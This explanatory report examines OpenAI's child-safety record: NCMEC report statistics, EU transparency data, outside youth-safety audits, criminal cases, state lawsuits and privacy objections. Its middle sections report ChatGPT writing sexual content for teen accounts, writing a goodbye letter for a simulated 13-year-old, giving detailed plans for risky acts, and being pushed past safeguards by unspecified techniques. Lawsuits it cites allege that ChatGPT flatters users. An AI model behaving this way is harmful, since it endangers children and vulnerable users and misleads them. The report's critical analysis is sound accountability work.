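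Much of what remains may not involve AI-generated images either. NCMEC says that more than 182,000 reports involved offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI-generated CSAM. That matches the sum of three rows in the table. The largest is the 145,000 reports of people using AI tools on CSAM files without prompts. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* instead describes this category as using AI to "engage with or alter" a CSAM file. "Engage with" could include uploading an existing file to a chatbot. Only the 7,000 reports of users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM, 4% of the 182,000, clearly involve such material.

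Pfefferkorn blames part of the confusion on the reporting form, which has a single checkbox labelled "Generative AI". Companies tick it for new AI-generated images, for text requests and for old photographs uploaded with a prompt. NCMEC replied that it was early in a multi-year overhaul of its reporting systems, but that better forms would help only if companies chose to fill them in.

OpenAI and xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, probably sent about half of the AI-linked reports that did not come from Amazon. OpenAI sent 75,027 in the first half of 2025, and xAI sent over 135,000 in the whole year. By the time the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire* appeared in June 2026, xAI had sent another 127,000. These numbers are not a sound basis for ranking the two companies' safety, because a higher count could mean more abuse, more thorough detection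 or a habit of filing more reports per case.

### How many reports investigators could use

Law enforcement couldn't act on any of Amazon's 1.1 million reports because they contained no information about a suspect or a location. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports also didn't include the file or its fingerprint. More than 90% of xAI's reports were also unusable at first, because they contained too little information about the user. After NCMEC raised this with X Corp., which runs the social network X, xAI resubmitted all its past reports with more detail.

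AI's role was unclear in 133,000 reports. NCMEC doesn't say how many of these were usable, but a report can identify a suspect well enough for the police to investigate without explaining how the person used AI.

More than 10% of companies' reports, across all types, lacked enough information to work out where the offence occurred. NCMEC also classed more than 4.5 million reports as "informational", meaning that the company had supplied too little information or that the imagery was already viral and had been reported many times.

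NCMEC names 12 companies that sent at least 100 reports and left adequate location information out of more than half of them. The list includes Amazon AI Services, xAI, Character Technologies and Invoke AI, but not OpenAI. OpenAI was also not among the eight companies Grassley questioned about poor reporting. This is mild evidence in OpenAI's favour, since it sent enough reports that NCMEC could have noticed a serious problem. But a company could leave adequate location information out of 49% of its reports and stay off the list, and a location alone doesn't make a report useful. Police could not act on over 80% of the Snapchat reports they gave feedback on.

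The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* summarises an August 2026 update in which NCMEC credited all eight companies with better reports. Amazon now has people check what it finds on the public web before it reports anything, and xAI includes relevant image-generation prompts in its reports. The total number of AI-linked reports for 2026 may well fall as a result of these changes, so a lower total would be weak evidence that abuse had fallen.

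### What the EU reports add

OpenAI also publishes yearly reports under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which cover actions it takes on content and accounts that the NCMEC totals leave out. In its report for 2024, OpenAI says that when a classifier flags an upload to a consumer service, the company temporarily removes the file and a human moderator reviews it. If the moderator judges it illegal, OpenAI removes it permanently and reports it to NCMEC.

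That makes false reporting on Amazon's scale unlikely, at least for uploads that a classifier flags. But OpenAI was describing its practice in 2024, before most of the growth in reports. On accuracy, it reports a 42% improvement in a general moderation model on an internal test, but gives no error rate for CSAM.

According to the same report, users who lose their accounts can generally appeal, and a person reviews the appeal. The number of bans OpenAI reverses on appeal would be a useful check on its mistakes, but an imperfect one, because people who did upload abuse material have good reason not to draw attention to it, and some innocent users will give up.

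For 2025 the numbers are in spreadsheets, and OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains how to read them. Several of its rules make the data hard to use for this subject:

- The category for the protection of minors is wider than sexual abuse and includes, for example, unsafe challenges.
- OpenAI sorts outside complaints by what the person alleged, even if its reviewers found a different violation or none.
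- One piece of content can lead to several actions, such as removal and an account ban, and OpenAI counts each separately.
- Warnings count as suspensions of service.

The rule on warnings will matter more in the report for 2026, because the current rules would put the 24-hour suspensions that began in November under the same heading as messages that only give a warning.

The cover letter lists ChatGPT, its search function, custom versions of ChatGPT, a developer forum and the first version of Sora, but not the API. OpenAI received no orders from EU governments to remove illegal content or provide information under the Act that year.

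### What OpenAI does not publish

OpenAI's totals for reports to NCMEC don't separate uploads of existing CSAM from attempts to generate new material. This is the most serious omission for judging the risk from generative models. If nearly all the reports concern uploads, ChatGPT is mainly another place where people bring abuse images they already have. But if a large share concerns attempts at generation, it matters most how many succeeded, which OpenAI doesn't publish either.

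The totals also aren't split by product, so they can't show whether the Sora app or the API accounts for a growing share. They don't show the number of distinct users or how many reports were supplemental.

OpenAI does not publish a count of false or retracted reports. Amazon's letter shows that a company can produce one, although Amazon did so only after a Senate inquiry.

Outcomes are the hardest to trace, partly because OpenAI may never learn what the police did with a report. According to its transparency page, OpenAI received 794 government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, for all types of crime, and made 126,597 reports to NCMEC. The gap suggests that only a small fraction of reports lead investigators back to OpenAI for further evidence. This is only an indirect indication of outcomes, since police may not need to ask for more if a report already contains enough. In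 addition, 77% of all CyberTipline reports in 2025 concerned users outside the United States, where investigators may take longer or use other channels.

NCMEC could provide some of the missing detail. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) asked it to define a "generative AI nexus", to count reports based on chatbot conversations separately from those based on AI-generated CSAM, and to name the companies that sent them. He also asked how many AI-linked reports for Georgia, his home state, NCMEC had judged "actionable".

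## What outsiders have found and said

OpenAI publishes almost no error rates for its safeguards, so tests by outsiders are more valuable. Most of these tests examine how ChatGPT responds to children who bring up suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. These subjects fall partly within the 2025 statement's list of prohibited uses, but the results are weak evidence of how well OpenAI handles CSAM, which it looks for with different tools.

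### Tests on sexual content

Auditors who want to test for sexual exploitation face the same legal risk that OpenAI complains of. For the Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), Canadian researchers tried to get harmful answers from AI systems in English and French. They tested six of the seven categories of harm in a Canadian bill, leaving out child sexual exploitation material because of its legal status. The rate of harmful answers ranged from under 2% on the most resistant system to about two thirds on the most permissive. Because the rates varied so much, nobody can reliably infer how a given company's model would have done in the missing category.

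Written text carries less legal risk. In April 2025, TechCrunch reported that ChatGPT would write sexual content for accounts registered to users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI said its rules already forbade this, blamed a bug and promised a fix. The rule had clearly failed, and OpenAI repeated it in its statement five months later.

OpenAI did better in a larger, more recent test, the basis of the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026). The institute is part of Common Sense Media, a US group that advises families on technology. ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched that August, is a collection of settings, classifiers and interface features for accounts that seem to belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. The institute ran more than 4,000 prompts, some before the launch and some after, and found that ChatGPT kept refusing explicit sexual roleplay. Fried (2026), in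 *Not safe for kids*, reported for Axios that ChatGPT "generally" avoided romantic roleplay too.

This is the best outside evidence in OpenAI's favour, but it covers only part of the problem. OpenAI's rules for under-18s also forbid first-person sexual roleplay that isn't explicit, which is harder to recognise. The testers also posed as teenagers, whereas much of the conduct described in the 2025 statement involves people who want sexual material about children. There seems to be very little public testing of how ChatGPT responds to those people.

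There is less evidence on video. Common Sense Media found in an earlier assessment that Sora posed risks to teenagers despite its safety features. In December 2025, Wired reported that people had used Sora to make suggestive videos of AI-generated children, and that some of the videos had spread on TikTok. OpenAI banned several accounts. Videos like these may be CSEM rather than CSAM. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the Sora app, so these findings are of little use for judging its current products.

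### Tests on self-harm and crises

The Youth AI Safety Institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18, mainly because of failures unrelated to sexual content. After the August launch, ChatGPT failed to refer a teenager to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where testers thought it should have. Testers also discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no parent received an alert. Parents received alerts only for accounts with weeks of such conversations.

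OpenAI disputes the finding on alerts. The company said most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were active, according to *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. OpenAI told Axios that linking two accounts can take several hours.

That could explain the result. An account with weeks of history has had time to finish linking, but it also has the record of sensitive conversations that the institute thinks an alert depends on, so the difference between old and new accounts fits both explanations. Testers could distinguish between the explanations by linking new accounts, waiting several days and then raising a sensitive subject. Even if OpenAI is right, parents would be wrong to assume that alerts work immediately.

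OpenAI's answer on crisis referrals is weaker. It said its own, larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline information displayed to under-18s over the period. But the increase might only mean that more conversations called for a referral, and it doesn't show in how many of those ChatGPT failed to give one.

The institute's result on age is more relevant to sexual content. Testers registered some accounts as adults and then told ChatGPT that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen version over many days of testing. OpenAI told Axios that it deliberately relies on several signals, can take up to two weeks to decide and applies some weaker protections in the meantime. So a 13-year-old who lies about their age may go days or longer without the stricter rule on roleplay, although the ban on CSAM applies to every account.

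Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates. The institute says it has complete editorial independence. If the funding affected the rating, it probably made the rating more favorable to OpenAI.

The most alarming figures come from *Safety Not Found*, a November 2026 study of ChatGPT's protections around self-harm, suicide and emotional dependence. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), the researchers judged 41% of ChatGPT's responses to simulated child users harmful, and 82% when they used simple techniques to get past its safeguards. In one case, ChatGPT wrote a goodbye letter for a simulated 13-year-old. It failed to notify parents in almost all cases.

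Newsroom America attributes the study to the "Center for Countering Digital Harm". It almost certainly means the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse and misinformation. This is because it credits the group with an earlier study, *Fake Friend*, which the nonprofit discusses in *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*

Newsroom America gives no sample size, scoring rules or reply from OpenAI, so it is hard to know how much to rely on the 41% figure. The figure also doesn't measure how often ChatGPT harms real children, because researchers who test safeguards choose prompts that are likely to expose failures, and most children's conversations are nothing like those prompts.

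*Fake Friend*, from 2025, classed more than half of 1,200 ChatGPT responses as dangerous, according to *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, an Associated Press story published by PBS. Journalists who reviewed over three hours of the conversations found that ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity but then gave detailed, personalised plans for it. OpenAI replied that its work on the problem was ongoing.

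The change from more than half in 2025 to 41% in 2026 would show progress only if the group had used the same prompts and scoring both times. The subjects appear to have changed. The 2025 study covered drug use, while the 2026 one added emotional dependence.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate also tested whether OpenAI acts on complaints. For *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers set up an account for a fictional 13-year-old girl in Dublin and used it to report harmful responses through the web form that OpenAI provides under the EU's Digital Services Act. OpenAI failed to respond to 19 of the 20 reports. The test was small and used a single account, and the reported content concerned self-harm, suicide and eating disorders. OpenAI may well treat a report of CSAM as more urgent.

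### Criminal cases

In October 2025, Forbes described what it called the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT user data. The warrant was part of the best-known child-exploitation case involving such data, which did not begin with a report from OpenAI. US investigators were trying to identify the administrator of a child-exploitation site on the dark web, who had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some harmless prompts. Investigators asked OpenAI for information about the account behind the prompts, but identified a suspect largely from personal details in the undercover chats.

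The case shows that police can use ChatGPT records to link an account to a suspect. It isn't evidence that OpenAI's detection works, because OpenAI didn't find the suspect.

A prosecution that began with an OpenAI report would be more informative, because it would show that the report gave police enough to act on. But it would still be one success among the more than 126,000 reports that OpenAI sent in half a year, and prosecutors rarely publicise the reports that don't lead to a case. A single failure shows that someone can get past a safeguard, but not how often people do.

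Court rulings help explain why human review matters. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four email attachments to known CSAM, and Google reported them without anyone there opening the files. An investigator then opened them without a warrant, which the federal appeals court for the western states ruled was an unconstitutional search. Other appeals courts have been more permissive. The problem doesn't arise in the same way if someone at the company has already looked at the file, so OpenAI's human review of flagged uploads should make its reports easier to use in court.

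### Lawsuits and regulators

State officials were pressing AI companies about sexual content before OpenAI published its statement. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other AI companies after Reuters revealed that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. They warned the companies that they would have to answer for it if they knowingly harmed children. The letter contained no finding that OpenAI had done the same as Meta.

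Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, the first state to do so, and British Columbia sued in September, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). On 14 October, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. All except Arizona have Republican attorneys general. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, describes the suits as part of a wider campaign that has moved from social media to AI, after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety.

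Eight U.S. states have sued OpenAI, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They say ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages some users to hurt themselves or others. The states want damages, civil penalties and court orders to change how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had built protections for young users that many competing products lack, that no system could be perfect, and that it wanted rules for the whole industry.

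Oregon followed on 17 November with a claim for $2.035 billion. *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026) quotes Attorney General Dan Rayfield's accusation that OpenAI knows ChatGPT is harming children and has misled the public about its safety. The state is suing under its consumer-protection law, so much of the case depends on what OpenAI told parents. According to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026), the 53-page complaint alleges that OpenAI often fails to confirm that a parent has agreed to a child's account and that users can easily bypass the safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens. Rayfield told OPB that no specific incident in Oregon had led to the suit.

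These are allegations, and a court may reject them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate says *Fake Friend* is helping Oregon's case, so the study and the lawsuit are not independent pieces of evidence against OpenAI.

OPB's account of the Oregon complaint covers suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and violence, but not sexual exploitation. Oregon has also sued over sexualised images of children, but that case concerns Grok, according to Newsroom America. This is weak evidence that OpenAI has had less trouble with such images than xAI, because attorneys general choose cases they think they can win, and Grok's images were more public than ChatGPT conversations are.

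Regulators do not seem to have published any findings on how OpenAI handles CSAM. That may change in the European Union. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Regulating ChatGPT Under the DSA* (2026) explains that the EU has designated ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine" under the Digital Services Act. Such services must assess the risks they pose, including the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, and pay for a yearly independent audit. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could check things that outside testers can't, such as how many flagged uploads turn out to be innocent.

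### Support and criticism from child-safety groups

OpenAI's April 2026 Blueprint opens with endorsements from respected people in child protection. Michelle DeLaune, the head of NCMEC, wrote that the organisation was "encouraged to see companies like OpenAI reflect on" safer design. She politely supported the company's attitude but did not endorse any particular recommendation.

Attorneys General Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, a Democrat, and Derek Brown of Utah, a Republican, were warmer, calling the Blueprint a "meaningful step" and praising its combination of detection, refusals and human oversight. But they added that the strength of a voluntary framework depends on how specific its commitments are and on the industry's willingness "to be held accountable against them". This is a sensible test, and the Blueprint does rather badly on specificity, since it sets no minimum accuracy for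 detection tools.

Jackson and Brown co-chair an AI task force at the Attorney General Alliance, and OpenAI is the task force's industry co-chair. The alliance's executive director, Karen White, also contributed an endorsement. The praise may be sincere, but it comes from OpenAI's partners, and OpenAI chose to print it.

Thorn is in a similar position, as both a partner in the 2024 principles and a supplier of OpenAI's detection tools. It therefore knows more about OpenAI's detection than almost any other outsider, but it also has a commercial reason not to embarrass a customer. Such close ties are hard to avoid because few organisations can lawfully work with CSAM, and companies need their help.

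NCMEC has still criticised the industry. In October 2023 it gave companies a way to mark individual files as AI-generated when they report them. It later complained that companies had marked just over 11,000 images and videos, and that its own staff were identifying AI-generated files at a significantly higher rate. Investigators need this label to decide which cases involve a real child in immediate danger. The complaint was about companies in general, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI labels its files well.

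### Privacy and false accusations

Civil-liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation have long opposed automated searches of people's private files and messages. They campaigned against Apple's 2021 plan to check iPhone photos for known CSAM before they reached its cloud storage. They argued that governments would push Apple to search for other material once the system existed, and that errors would expose innocent people to suspicion. Apple dropped the plan in 2022.

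The comparison with ChatGPT is imperfect. Apple would have searched photos on a person's own phone, whereas users send their ChatGPT conversations to OpenAI's servers, where the company can already read them. But people confide in chatbots. A survivor may describe childhood abuse to ChatGPT, and a therapist or novelist may have good reasons to write about it. A classifier that looks for sexual content about minors could flag any of these conversations, and a stranger might then read it.

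OpenAI says it limits human review to flagged cases and gives access only to trained experts on the responsible teams. These limits reduce the number of people who read private conversations, but they don't address the objection to automated monitoring itself, because software has to check innocent conversations to find abusive ones.

The best-documented false accusation comes from Google. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported that a father in San Francisco had photographed an infection on his toddler's body for a doctor. Google's system flagged the photos as CSAM, and the company closed the father's account and reported him. Police investigated and cleared him, but Google stood by its decision to close the account.

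OpenAI could easily face the same situation, since a worried parent might upload such a photograph and ask ChatGPT about the rash. Human review would catch many of these mistakes but not all, and Google also used human reviewers. OpenAI lets banned users appeal, but outsiders can rarely judge a complaint about a ban because they see neither the file nor the reviewer's reasons.

Under the warnings OpenAI introduced in November 2026, someone whose prompt a classifier wrongly flags may lose access for a day instead of losing the account. The warnings apparently don't cover uploads, so a parent who uploads a medical photograph of their child could still lose the account.
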